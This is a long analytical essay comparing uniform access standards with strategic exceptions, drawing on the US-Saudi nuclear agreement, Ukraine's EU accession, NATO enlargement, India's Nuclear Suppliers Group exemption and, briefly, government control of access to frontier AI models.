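# Uniform standards and strategic exceptions in access to powerful technology

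## What access standards and strategic exceptions are

Many bodies control access to something others want, such as membership of a union, a trade regime, a weapons technology or one of the most capable AI models. Most of them state conditions and promise to judge every applicant by them. That promise is hard to keep when an applicant falls short but matters for security, because the body may lose an ally if it rejects the applicant.

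In a recent example from nuclear power, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement in July 2026 that would let American companies supply reactors and fuel to the kingdom. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had signed a similar agreement in 2009 on strict terms. The UAE gave up uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, which can both yield material for bombs as well as reactors. It also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before any US exports under the agreement. The protocol gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) access to more sites and information than the basic treaty safeguards do. President Obama's message to Congress, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), presented these terms as a potential model for the region.

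Saudi Arabia got easier terms. Its agreement with the United States does not require the Additional Protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Instead, a bilateral safeguards agreement covers only the sites where the two countries cooperate. The two governments will study enrichment for two years and may then agree in writing to allow it, up to 5 percent uranium-235 at first and up to 20 percent after a further study. In early December 2026, AGSI expected the agreement to enter into force by the end of the month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

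The Arms Control Association opposes the deal, which it regards as a break with long-standing policy. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whom NPR quoted in *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), said the deal upholds "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". Part of the disagreement is about which standard should apply. US law lists nine criteria for such agreements, and the administration sent this one to Congress without claiming an exemption from any of them. The Additional Protocol is not among the nine. Successive administrations had pressed for it as a matter of policy, and since the 2020 defence authorisation act a president who leaves it out has had to justify the omission to Congress.

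### The terms

A uniform standard is a requirement that applies in the same way to every applicant. A process is merit-based when an applicant advances only once an assessor finds that it meets the stated criteria. Buras (2026), in *Overhauling the EU's Enlargement Policy*, describes the European Union's version, in which a candidate's level of preparation counts but geopolitical considerations don't. Uniformity and merit usually occur together, but not always. A body could run a merit-based process with different criteria for different groups, and a first-come queue would be uniform without measuring merit.

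A strategic exception is more favourable treatment that an applicant receives because of its security or political importance, not because it meets the criteria. Ganapathy (2026), in *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, calls the Saudi terms a strategic exception and attributes them to Washington's view of Riyadh as a dependable partner that China might otherwise court. If a supplier waives a requirement because the applicant offers equal protection by another route, that is a technical judgement, not a strategic exception. The Trump administration defends the bilateral safeguards on this ground, as an adequate substitute for the Additional Protocol. The defence is weak on coverage because the Additional Protocol exists largely to help inspectors find undeclared sites, and the bilateral text does not appear to let them ask for access to such sites.

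Staged access means releasing a technology to successive groups of users, with conditions at each stage. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model this way in June 2026, after the US government raised concerns. Staging is compatible with a uniform standard as long as everyone seeking entry to a given stage faces the same test. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for instance, proposes basing access to the most capable systems on legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. An organisation admitted to an early group solely because of its political influence would be a strategic exception.

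### Who sets the criteria, who assesses and who decides

Controlling access involves setting criteria, assessing who meets them, and deciding whether to grant access, and different bodies may do each. For US nuclear agreements, Congress wrote the nine criteria, and the executive branch assesses the partner country in a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement. The president then approves the agreement, and Congress has 90 days of continuous session to block it.

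The same law sets a procedure for exceptions. A president may exempt an agreement from a criterion if they find that it would seriously prejudice US non-proliferation objectives or otherwise jeopardise the common defence. An exempted agreement takes effect only if both houses of Congress vote for it. An ordinary agreement takes effect unless both houses vote against it, and the president can veto that rejection. An open exception to the statute is therefore harder to obtain than an ordinary approval. The Additional Protocol was not one of the nine criteria, so the administration could drop it by reporting to Congress, without a vote.

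When separate bodies set the criteria, assess applicants and decide whom to admit, the assessor's finding that an applicant falls short stays on record even if the applicant is admitted as an exception. A body that does all three can relax the criteria or the assessment until the applicant passes, and outsiders then cannot tell an exception from an ordinary pass. Formal separation gives only partial protection. For example, the administration that negotiated the Saudi agreement also wrote the assessment of it, and the Arms Control Association objects that the unclassified version does not deal adequately with Saudi threats to build a nuclear bomb if Iran does.

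In AI, developers did these jobs themselves from the start. They chose who could use their most powerful models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. In July 2026, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that the White House had begun to dictate which companies and other entities got access. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official told it that the administration does not approve releases by private companies.

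Vague criteria have much the same effect as combined roles, because they leave the decision-maker free to find that a friend qualifies. Christina Davis, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that states want this freedom. Davis and Pratt (2020) examined membership in 231 multilateral organisations with an economic mandate, excluding universal bodies with open membership to isolate cases where existing members can choose whom to admit. In *Who Joins the Club?*, Davis (2025) summarises her wider research as showing that states write flexible accession rules on purpose, and that geopolitical alignment predicts membership better than economic policy or quality of government does. If she is right, such organisations normally favour allies and rarely apply strictly uniform standards. Her evidence does not show that each allied member got in below the stated standard, though. Alignment also affects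 which states want to join, as a scholarly review of her book *Discriminatory Clubs* notes.

### Four forms of exception

Exceptions differ in which part of the process they change.

- Lower bar: the favoured applicant has to meet fewer or weaker criteria. Saudi Arabia's agreement without the Additional Protocol is one example, and India's 2008 exemption from an international rule on nuclear exports is another.
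- Faster review: the criteria stay the same, but the body assesses the favoured applicant sooner or in fewer steps. EU officials discussed a "fast-track" of this kind for Ukraine in March 2026, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Political accession first*.
- Entry before compliance: the applicant comes in first and has to meet the criteria afterwards. UNN's *EU considers 5 steps for Ukraine's accession as early as 2027* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes a plan for "reverse enlargement", in which a country would join with limited privileges and gain the rest as it reformed.
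- Separate category: a general rule sorts applicants into groups with different terms, so that favoured ones need no individual exception. The US nuclear criteria demand IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities from partners without nuclear weapons, and do not demand them from recognised nuclear-weapon states.

A faster review does the least damage to the standard, provided that the assessors still have time to find faults. Entry before compliance depends on what the gatekeeper can withhold or take back later. A union can withhold voting rights, and an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer, but nobody can take back knowledge of how a centrifuge works. A separate category is the hardest form to recognise, because on paper everyone in a group gets equal treatment and the favour lies in who belongs to which group.

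### Arguments for uniform standards

Applicants who can read a standard can plan around it, because they know what to spend money on and roughly when they will qualify. By contrast, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that people outside the administration understand little about how the White House's "trusted partner" programme works, despite strong demand for places. The programme gives chosen companies early use of advanced AI models.

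A standard also gives applicants a reason to change. Marta Kos, the EU's enlargement commissioner, said in a speech that "full membership comes only after full reforms" (Kyiv Independent, *EU says no shortcut to Ukraine reforms amid 2027 membership speculation*, 2026). The German Marshall Fund's *EU Enlargement and Democracy* argues that even the security case for enlargement fails if the link between democratic reform and accession is unclear. The incentive works only on applicants that want entry more than they dislike the conditions. The United States and Saudi Arabia, for example, negotiated for more than a decade, and the United States gave way.

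Equal treatment matters to the gatekeeper as well as to the applicants, because every exception affects the next negotiation. Matthew Bunn, a proliferation expert at Harvard, told NPR that Iran was less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to. But where exceptions already exist, the appeal to equal treatment is weaker and can even support another exception. The Saudis had seen the United States give Japan advance consent to reprocess spent fuel, and give South Korea a possible route to enrichment. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, demanding more of a long-time partner looked to some like discrimination.

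The remaining argument is that a careless or hostile recipient could pass the technology on or misuse it, which is often why access conditions exist. Press reports describe a possible "black box" enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, which Americans would build and run so that Saudi staff never handled the centrifuge technology. The Arms Control Association argues that information could still leak through the joint study or the details the Saudi regulator needs to know, and that the kingdom could seize the plant if relations broke down. According to the US government's own assessment, Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive export-control rules.

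### Arguments for exceptions

Some needs are too urgent to wait for a full review. Ukraine's bid to join the European Union is the usual example, and Buras warns that leaving its status unresolved could make the country unstable or even hostile. Refusal and delay also cause harm, which reviewers will tend to miss if they examine only the applicant's faults.

Shared defence is another reason to give a partner access, since a partner that helps guard the gatekeeper's border or computer networks may do so better with the restricted good. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) records a statement by Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and other companies that defenders need AI models comparable to those attackers use. The companies were arguing for openly downloadable models, in which several of them have a commercial stake, but the same reasoning supports giving allies access to restricted ones.

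Governments most often argue that a refused partner will go to a rival. Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn to China or Russia, as Geo News reported in *US, Saudi Arabia reach landmark civil nuclear power deal* (2026). The Arms Control Association doubts that it would. Both countries already have nuclear dealings with the kingdom, but neither has supplied enrichment technology, and Russia's state company prefers to sell reactors with lifetime fuel supplies. That record is decent evidence against the Saudi claim, though it cannot show what either country would do after a final American refusal. Partners may also leave without joining a rival. In *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, an executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere said allied governments will work with American technology where they can and "build around what we can't".

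### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier controls a technology whose leak would do it 1,000 units of harm. A recipient that complies with the security standard has a 2% chance of leaking the technology, and one that does not comply has a 6% chance. Admitting an ordinary applicant brings 30 units of benefit, and admitting a strategic one brings 80. The net value of admission is the benefit minus the expected harm from a leak.

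| Applicant | Benefit | Expected leak cost | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, compliant | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Ordinary, non-compliant | 30 | 60 | −30 |
| Strategic, compliant | 80 | 20 | +60 |
| Strategic, non-compliant | 80 | 60 | +20 |

The supplier refuses the non-compliant ordinary applicant because admitting it would produce a net loss (30 − 60 = −30). It admits the equally non-compliant strategic applicant because that exception, considered alone, produces a net gain (80 − 60 = +20).

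Now suppose that two existing members see the exception and stop following the standard. Each one's chance of a leak rises from 2% to 6%, which adds 40 units of expected loss per member, or 80 in total. The exception's net value is now 20 − 80 = −60. It would also be negative if only one member stopped following the standard (20 − 40 = −20), or if the chance of both stopping together were above 25%.

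The table also shows when refusing an exception is better than granting it. A strategic applicant is worth 60 units if it complies and 20 if it is admitted without complying. If nothing is lost when a refused applicant leaves, refusal is better whenever the chance of compliance exceeds one in three. If losing the applicant to a rival does 40 units of harm, that chance has to exceed 60%. This assumes that a refused applicant either complies or leaves. Much of the disagreement between defenders and critics of an exception is about how likely the applicant is to comply and how much harm its departure would do.

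The relaxation step has a counterpart in the Gulf. In the 2009 agreement, the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. The Arms Control Association expects that the UAE could use this to reopen its commitments. Ganapathy expects the UAE to react if Saudi Arabia starts enrichment, but does not predict an immediate renegotiation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-proliferation organisation, warns that other current and future partners may seek similar terms.

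The example assumes values for the harm from a leak, both leak probabilities, the benefit of each admission and the reaction of existing members. Real decision-makers rarely know any of these well. They can usually check whether an applicant meets a criterion, but they seldom know how much meeting it lowers the risk, and they learn how other members react only after granting the exception. The calculation also measures every gain and loss on one scale and treats them all as the supplier's, although a leak may mostly harm third countries that had no part in the decision.

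Four questions can be used to compare cases as different as EU membership and access to an AI model. What was the standard, and did it apply to everyone before the favoured applicant arrived? Which form did the exception take? What conditions did the gatekeeper demand in return, and could it enforce them after entry? How did the applicant behave afterwards, and what were the effects on the members and other applicants who saw the exception made?

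## Ukraine and the European Union's merit-based accession

Ukraine applied to join the European Union on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion. EU leaders have insisted that the country must qualify on merit like any other candidate. By late November 2026 they had not waived any formal requirement, though they had moved Ukraine through the first stage unusually fast. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may also have graded Ukraine generously in its latest report. Hungary delayed Ukraine's progress for long periods, partly over matters outside the entry criteria.

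### The criteria and the steps

EU leaders set the basic conditions for membership at a summit in Copenhagen in 1993. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can cope with competition inside the Union, and it must be able to apply the acquis, the body of EU law. The Copenhagen criteria also include the Union's capacity to absorb new members, a condition no candidate can meet by its own efforts. *EU Enlargement* (2026), a paper from the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, argues that the EU has stalled on the internal reforms it would need for 30 or more members. So a well-prepared country might still have to wait.

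Negotiators divide the acquis into 35 chapters, such as fisheries, public procurement and the judiciary. The Commission compares national law with EU law in the first 33, a process called screening, and since 2020 it has grouped those 33 into six clusters. The last two chapters cover the new member's place in the EU institutions and leftover issues, and negotiators settle them at the end. Press reports use both counts. UNN's *The European Commission does not specify an accession date for Ukraine* (2026), which relays a Politico report, gives 35, while UNN's *The EU opens the way for Ukraine to the final negotiating clusters* (2026) gives 33.

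| Cluster | Chapters | Opened with Ukraine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fundamentals | 5 | 15 June 2026 |
| 6. External relations | 2 | 14 July 2026 |
| 2. Internal market | 9 | 13 October 2026 |
| 3. Competitiveness and inclusive growth | 8 | 13 October 2026 |
| 4. Green agenda and sustainable connectivity | 4 | Not open by 20 November 2026 |
| 5. Resources, agriculture and cohesion | 5 | Not open by 20 November 2026 |

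The four open clusters contain 24 chapters, which matches the count of 24 out of 33 in The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (2026).

Opening a cluster only starts the negotiation. The member states may set opening benchmarks, which a candidate must meet before talks on a cluster begin, and they set closing benchmarks for each chapter. When the candidate meets the closing benchmarks, the two sides provisionally close the chapter, but the EU can reopen it if the country slips back. The chapters on the judiciary and on justice and home affairs also have interim benchmarks. A candidate cannot start closing chapters until the member states accept an Interim Benchmark Assessment Report (IBAR) finding that it has met these, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EC releases annual enlargement report on Ukraine's EU path* (2026).

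Every step of accession needs the backing of all member states, Jones reports in *Ukraine's call to join EU in 2027 forces major re-think* (Euronews). The final accession treaty needs unanimous approval from the Council (the body of member-state ministers), a majority of all members of the European Parliament, and ratification in every member state. In France, ratification requires a three-fifths majority in parliament or a referendum, according to SWP. So the Commission assesses candidates, but the member states decide, and each has dozens of opportunities to block accession.

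### From application to open clusters

Ukraine became a candidate for EU membership in June 2022, less than four months after it applied. Bosnia and Herzegovina, which applied in February 2016, waited until December 2022 for the same status. The Commission set seven reform steps for Ukraine to complete after it became a candidate. According to a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), the EU's leaders agreed in December 2023 to open negotiations, having concluded that Ukraine met the preconditions, and a first conference formally opened them on 25 June 2024. Screening of all the negotiating clusters ended in September 2025.

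The next step took another nine months because Hungary refused its consent. According to KSE Institute's *EU Accession Tracker* (2026), Hungary first tied progress to the rights of the Hungarian minority in Ukraine, especially in the western region of Zakarpattia. This demand had a basis in the accession criteria, which include minority protection, but Hungary then widened it into a general political veto on Ukraine's accession. In April 2026 Hungarian voters removed Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, and on 3 June his successor, Péter Magyar, lifted the veto after Ukraine gave assurances on minority rights. The fundamentals cluster opened twelve days later, and the foreign-policy cluster followed on 14 July, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine unlocks foreign policy part of EU membership process* (2026).

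Hungary caused a shorter delay in the autumn. It refused to approve the screening results for the last two clusters at four working-group meetings between 20 October and 10 November, according to European Pravda's *Венгрия сняла вето с первого решения об открытии кластеров 4 и 5* (2026). Ukraine's parliament had already passed a law on the education rights of national minorities on 12 October, according to Digi24's *Pas important pentru parcursul european al Republicii Moldova și Ucrainei* (2026). Hungary gave no reason for refusing. Diplomats suspected that its new government did not want to look too accommodating towards Ukraine, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Ungaria renunță la obiecții și permite avansarea negocierilor de aderare la UE*. On 20 November the member states' ambassadors approved the results without discussion. All 27 states still had to agree on a common negotiating position,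 and the next scheduled ministerial meeting that could open the clusters was on 15 December, according to UA.News' *Hungary has lifted its veto on moving forward with negotiations* (2026).

These delays also depart from a uniform standard, but they hurt the applicant. A country can meet the published conditions for a step and still be blocked because one member wants something else. Ukraine's delay also held up the country that applied days after it and has moved in parallel with it, Moldova, although the Moldovan government said nobody had objected to Moldova. North Macedonia still cannot advance until it amends its constitution to mention Bulgarians among its peoples. Defenders of the merit-based process therefore have to explain why members may add their own conditions when the Commission may not drop any.

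### Faster work and generous marks

During Hungary's veto, the Commission and Ukraine carried on with the technical work as if the talks were open, a practice officials call frontloading. The Commission drew up a ten-point reform plan, with an emphasis on corruption, so that Ukraine would have met many of its benchmarks by the time the veto ended. On 17 March 2026 Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, declared all six clusters informally open, as reported in European Pravda's *EU enlargement commissioner declares all six clusters unofficially open for Ukraine* (2026). Frontloading helps explain how four clusters could open within four months of the veto ending. It sped up the review without changing the benchmarks. Albania also moved quickly, opening all six clusters in just over a year.

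Candidate status is a harder case, because Ukraine received it before taking the seven steps. But the EU risked little by granting it early, since the status brings no vote or seat and a country can be left at that stage indefinitely. In November 2026 the Commission still described Georgia, whose accession process has in practice halted, as "a candidate country in name only", according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress*.

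The best evidence of a lower bar comes from the Commission's report of 4 November 2026. According to European Pravda's *Как украинцы заставили Еврокомиссию признать прогресс в Украине и что нам обещают* (2026), the Commission found that Ukraine's reforms had slowed markedly over the year, and that in eight chapters the pace had dropped even from 2025. Yet Ukraine's readiness score rose by 4.5 points, its largest annual gain. To justify good marks for the two justice chapters, the Commission counted reforms from the autumn of 2026, although UNN's *Ukraine's Accession to the EU* (2026) gives the reporting period as September 2025 to September 2026. The corruption grade also rose. The Commission said this happened in spite of the authorities, because the grade also reflects the work of civil society and of the anti-corruption investigators and prosecutors. European Pravda attributes the search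 for favourable evidence to the war and to a reluctance to separate Ukraine from better-prepared Moldova.

Some of this is defensible. Readiness can keep rising while reform slows, because slower reform still adds to readiness, though a record rise in a slow year is odd. It is also fair to credit independent agencies for pursuing corruption, since the criterion concerns what a country's institutions do, regardless of what its ministers want. The late cut-off looks more like a favour, unless every candidate had the same extension.

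Parts of the report were critical. The Commission expressed "notable concern" at the lack of structural anti-corruption reform and found that most of the priority reforms it had agreed with Kyiv the previous December were still outstanding, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas ve a Ucrania a la zaga de Moldavia* (2026). Ukraine's courts had 2,505 vacant posts. An annual grade does not close a negotiating chapter, and the IBAR, which Ukraine hopes to pass in the first half of 2027, matters much more. Lenient marking there would lower the standard for accession itself.

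### Reverse enlargement

In early 2026 the Commission considered a much larger departure. President Volodymyr Zelensky wanted a US-brokered peace deal with Russia to set 2027 as the date for Ukraine's membership. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called that date out of the question. Several diplomats told Euronews that the EU could not realistically commit to a deadline but could hardly reject one in a peace settlement. According to *EU declines to speculate on Ukraine's entry date* (Fornusek, 2026), a Commission spokesperson declined to speculate about dates when Politico reported the plan for reverse enlargement in February.

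Jones and SWP describe the plan in roughly this sequence:

1. The EU and Ukraine would agree a special accession treaty, and all 27 member states would ratify it.
2. Ukraine would become a member, or an "affiliate", immediately.
3. The EU would withhold the full benefits of its budget and single market, and possibly some of Ukraine's voting rights in the Council.
4. Ukraine would gain the missing rights as it completed its economic, legal and social reforms.

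Ukraine would also have had fewer obligations at first. SWP raises the possibility of excluding Ukraine from the Common Agricultural Policy long-term or even permanently, because its accession would increase the EU's farmland by a quarter. One official told Euronews that up to seven other candidates could receive member status at the same time.

The outlines left open what would happen if reform stalled. The EU could withhold the remaining rights, which would preserve some of the incentive to reform, but it could not easily revoke membership because the EU treaties contain no procedure for expelling a member. The likely result was therefore a partial membership with no end date. That might be tolerable for a country without a veto, but if Ukraine had full votes on foreign policy or the budget, it could use them to bargain for the remaining rights even if it had not reformed its courts.

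EU ambassadors rejected fast-track "reverse enlargement" for Ukraine at a dinner in Brussels in early March with Björn Seibert, a close aide to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Several capitals had agreed on their position beforehand. *EU states reject proposal for fast-track 'reverse enlargement' for Ukraine* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) relays Politico's account, which cites anonymous diplomats. One said governments wanted to anchor Ukraine in the EU but could not scrap the merit-based system. Others called the model unworkable for any candidate, and a senior diplomat complained that the Commission had created false hopes.

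SWP also objects that reduced voting rights would make Ukraine a second-class member, which no country has had to accept on joining. The plan would also have failed to avoid the vetoes. It would have allowed Ukraine to postpone its reforms, but Hungary and every other member would still have had to ratify the treaty. In March, Orbán, who was still in office, said that accession in 2027 was "not up for debate".

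### Association and gradual integration

Gradual integration lets a candidate country that makes enough progress join EU programmes or parts of the single market before it becomes a member. EU leaders, meeting as the European Council, adopted it as policy in 2023 without guidelines on how to carry it out. In June 2026 they described the version for the Western Balkans as merit-based and reversible, according to Независен Весник's *Европските лидери ќе имаат стратешка дискусија за проширувањето во октомври 2026* (2026). Reversibility is the main advantage of gradual integration over reverse enlargement, since the EU can withdraw market access from an outsider far more easily than it can suspend a member.

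Its weakness is that it may not satisfy a country that wants the political commitment more than the market access. To address this, SWP proposed in April 2026 a new kind of "accession association" for Ukraine, which would be a step towards membership and include security and defence. The EU would reaffirm its promise to admit Ukraine and keep the ordinary process for the Western Balkans. This would make an exception for one country without giving a partly qualified state a say in EU decisions.

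An association would still be subject to national vetoes, though. Dutch voters rejected Ukraine's existing association agreement in an advisory referendum in 2016, and it came fully into force only in September 2017. The label also guarantees little by itself. When leaders discussed "associate membership" for Canada in October 2026, a New Union Post headline called it an informal name for a stronger alliance. The headline appeared alongside the outlet's article *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026).

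### The June conclusions and the November package

The leaders' wording became less urgent during 2026. On 19 March the European Council (2026) invited ministers to open the clusters "without delay", in line with the merit-based approach. A draft for the June summit called for opening the remaining clusters as soon as possible, according to El Informador's *Líderes de la UE 'frenan' a Ucrania* (2026). In the final text, the European Council (2026) dropped any mention of speed and said only that it "looks forward to" the opening of the remaining clusters, again on the basis of merit. It used the same phrase for Moldova.

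It is unclear who removed the reference to speed. UNN's *The European Union at the summit adopted conclusions on Ukraine* (2026) credited Magyar, but European Pravda's *Від Путіна до членства* (2026) said his claim to have changed the decision was untrue. The softer wording may have been one of the concessions needed for agreement, because these were the first conclusions on Ukraine that all 27 leaders had endorsed since March 2025, as Zamponi (2026) and a colleague note in a European Parliament briefing. The change did little to slow the talks, since the next cluster opened less than four weeks later.

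On 4 November, the European Commission's *2026 Enlargement Package shows that reform commitment delivers progress towards EU membership* (2026) announced the annual review, which for the first time came with one-year roadmaps for the four most advanced candidates. In its statement, which Calea Europeană's *Extinderea UE* (2026) quotes at length, the Commission called enlargement both firmly merit-based and an investment in Europe's collective security. It also promised talks on gradual integration within six months, covering energy, transport, digital policy and defence.

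| Candidate | Chapters closed by November 2026 | Planned next | Target for ending talks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montenegro | 21 | Close the other 12, sign the treaty in June 2027 | December 2026 |
| Albania | 4 | Close the other 29 | End of 2027 |
| Moldova | 0 | Close 25 in 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Ukraine | 0 | Close 7 in 2027 | End of 2028 |

Most of these dates come from Babel's *The European Commission published a report on EU enlargement* (2026). The draft Politico saw gave Moldova more than 20 chapters, and ABC Color gives 25 for the published roadmap. Ukraine's seven chapters begin with education and culture in the first half of 2027. The other six follow in the second half: research, industrial policy, intellectual property, social policy and employment, foreign and security policy, and external relations.

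The Commission called Moldova's target date ambitious but achievable, and Ukraine's only ambitious. If Ukraine closes all seven chapters in 2027, it will have 26 left for 2028. Montenegro had closed 7 by November 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Enlargement*, so it will have closed 26 in about 13 months if it finishes in December 2026. But Montenegro has been negotiating since 2012 and had already opened every chapter by the start of those 13 months. Ukraine would have to match that pace two and a half years after opening its first cluster, during the war or soon after it. One diplomat estimated that a joint EU-Ukrainian working group could triple the pace of reform, which suggests how far behind Ukraine is.

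Moldova's separate timetable also matters for the merit-based standard, because keeping the two countries together would have required the EU to slow Moldova down or overstate Ukraine's progress. The roadmaps in effect end the pairing, although European Pravda suggests that a wish to preserve it influenced Ukraine's grades.

### Does delay reward Russia?

Zelensky argues that Russia will do everything it can to block Ukraine's accession unless the peace deal sets a date for it. Kos says that outside powers use pressure to make it politically harder for candidates to move closer to the EU, and that a slow process gives them time to do so. SWP adds that candidates fall further behind member states economically the longer they stay outside the EU.

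This is a good argument against needless delay, and much of the delay in 2025 and 2026 was needless by the EU's own account. The March conclusions, which followed a favourable Commission assessment, called for the clusters to open, but Hungary prevented this until June. Curbing vetoes over intermediate steps would have saved months without changing any benchmark.

The security argument is much less persuasive as a case for admitting Ukraine before it has reformed. Membership would give Ukraine less protection than its supporters may hope. The EU treaties contain a mutual-assistance clause, but SWP judges that the Union cannot provide adequate security and that only individual European states could offer guarantees. Early entry could even help Russia if Ukraine's institutions were weak enough for outsiders to influence its votes. A single government can obstruct the Union, as Hungary did when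 its dissent kept EU leaders from agreeing on a common text about Ukraine for more than a year.

### Fairness to the Western Balkans

An exception for Ukraine would look unfair to countries that have spent a decade or more meeting the ordinary conditions. Montenegro, in its fifteenth year of talks, has the clearest grounds for complaint. Under reverse enlargement, Ukraine might have become a member with no chapters closed. Extending the offer to seven other candidates would have answered the complaint about favouritism, but it would have made Montenegro's work on its 33 chapters count for less.

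So far Ukraine has not overtaken any country that was close to joining. Montenegro and Albania are ahead of it on every measure in the November package, and Moldova is ahead on the pace planned for 2027. Most of the states Ukraine has passed had stopped making progress. Serbia made no substantive progress in its negotiations during the year, and the Commission said Bosnia and Herzegovina was "increasingly disengaging" from its EU path. North Macedonia has a stronger grievance, because a dispute with Bulgaria is holding it back and Brussels has not given it a comparable push.

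The Western Balkan governments also want different things. According to SWP, Montenegro fears lasting discrimination if new members receive fewer rights, while the Albanian and even the Serbian government have signalled that they would accept limits in return for rapid entry. Such an offer may suit a country that expects to wait years, even if it seems unfair to one that is close to qualifying.

### Discipline after entry and the safeguard clauses

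The strongest reason for requiring reform before membership is the EU's record with countries that have already joined. Romania and Bulgaria entered in 2007 with unfinished work on their courts and on corruption. Their accession treaty allowed the EU to postpone entry by a year, but it did not. Instead, it monitored them under a special mechanism until 2023, which SWP judges was not particularly effective. After joining, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia weakened institutions they had built up to qualify. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, but the procedure is long and politically sensitive. It can also withhold funds and seek fines, which gives it some leverage, but less than it has over a country still hoping to join.

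Under reverse enlargement, Ukraine would have had to earn the benefits that Romania and Bulgaria mostly had from the start, which counts in the plan's favour. Their history therefore does not prove that the plan would have failed, but it does show that the EU tends not to use the penalties it has written down. That is a reason to doubt that it would withhold Ukraine's rights for years.

Kos proposes putting stronger safeguard clauses into the next accession treaties, starting with Montenegro's. She calls them an insurance policy that a rule-abiding member would never notice. Past treaties already had clauses for economic disruption, the single market and cooperation in justice, so the new element would be a penalty for backsliding on commitments such as the rule of law. However, Deschide.md's *Consiliul European cere reforme pentru extinderea UE și pregătirea instituțiilor europene* reports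 that the leaders at the October summit discussed temporary restrictions on farming, the labour market or EU funds if a new member's entry caused imbalances. Such restrictions would protect existing members from competition and cost, but would not address a government taking control of its courts.

A third proposal would deny new members a veto in areas such as sanctions, tax and the budget, either temporarily or permanently. This directly addresses the fear of another Orbán, but it would create a separate category of member. A new member that broke the rules would face penalties that an older one could escape for the same conduct. If every new treaty contained the clause, entrants would at least be treated alike, and Ukraine would need no special terms. SWP noted in April that nobody had explained how the rule-of-law clauses would work, and doubted they would satisfy the member states that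 want deeper EU reform first. The October summit did not resolve this, and the New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) found no change of approach in the summit's conclusions.

### Finland and Sweden in NATO

Supporters of a quick route for Ukraine sometimes point to Finland and Sweden, which joined NATO without a Membership Action Plan. NATO created the plan in 1999 as a programme of advice and yearly reviews for countries that hope to join. The two countries applied together in May 2022 and received invitations six weeks later. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024.

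Finland and Sweden could skip NATO's Membership Action Plan because hardly anyone doubted that they already met the standard it prepares countries for. Both were established democracies and EU members, and their armed forces had worked with NATO since the 1990s. The allies would have learned little from another round of preparation. Ukraine's EU case is different because its unfinished steps concern courts, prosecutors and anti-corruption policy, where the Commission reports serious shortcomings. The Nordic example supports dropping reviews that have become a formality, but not admitting a country before it fixes such shortcomings.

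Even well-qualified applicants had to wait for every NATO member to ratify their accession. Türkiye and Hungary delayed ratification, and Türkiye obtained commitments on Kurdish groups and arms exports in return for its consent. Sweden waited 22 months in all. In July 2023 the allies also dropped the requirement for a Membership Action Plan for Ukraine, but said they would invite Ukraine only when allies agreed and conditions were met. Nearly three years later, SWP still considered NATO membership for Ukraine improbable, at least in the medium term.

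## India's 2008 exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule

On 6 September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members export most of the world's nuclear material and equipment, exempted India by name from a condition it set for every other country outside the five recognised nuclear powers. This was a larger concession than EU governments made to Ukraine, which they refused to admit before it met their conditions. India has since bought uranium and reactors while keeping its nuclear weapons. It also wants to join the group, whose members disagree about whether to assess India's case individually or use criteria that would apply to any country in its position.

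### The group and its rule

In 1974 India tested its first nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that ran with heavy water from the United States. Seven supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group the next year, according to *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024). The group has since grown to 48 governments, which adopt guidelines by consensus, so a single member can block a change. The guidelines have no legal force of their own. Each government applies them through its national export licences, and the group does not rule on individual sales.

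Part 1 of the guidelines covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment plants. They are called the "trigger list" because exporting them triggers a demand for IAEA inspections. Part 2 covers dual-use items, which are industrial goods that could also help a country make a bomb.

Until 1992, a supplier could sell a country a reactor as long as the IAEA could inspect that reactor and its fuel. The country's other plants did not have to be open to inspection. At a meeting in Warsaw that year, the group's members agreed to require full-scope safeguards, meaning inspections of all of a buyer's current and future nuclear activities, before any significant new export to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The group's account of its history, revised for the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), calls this "a uniform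 standard of supply". In slides from May 2026, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) still lists a "common, non-discriminatory standard for transfers" among its goals.

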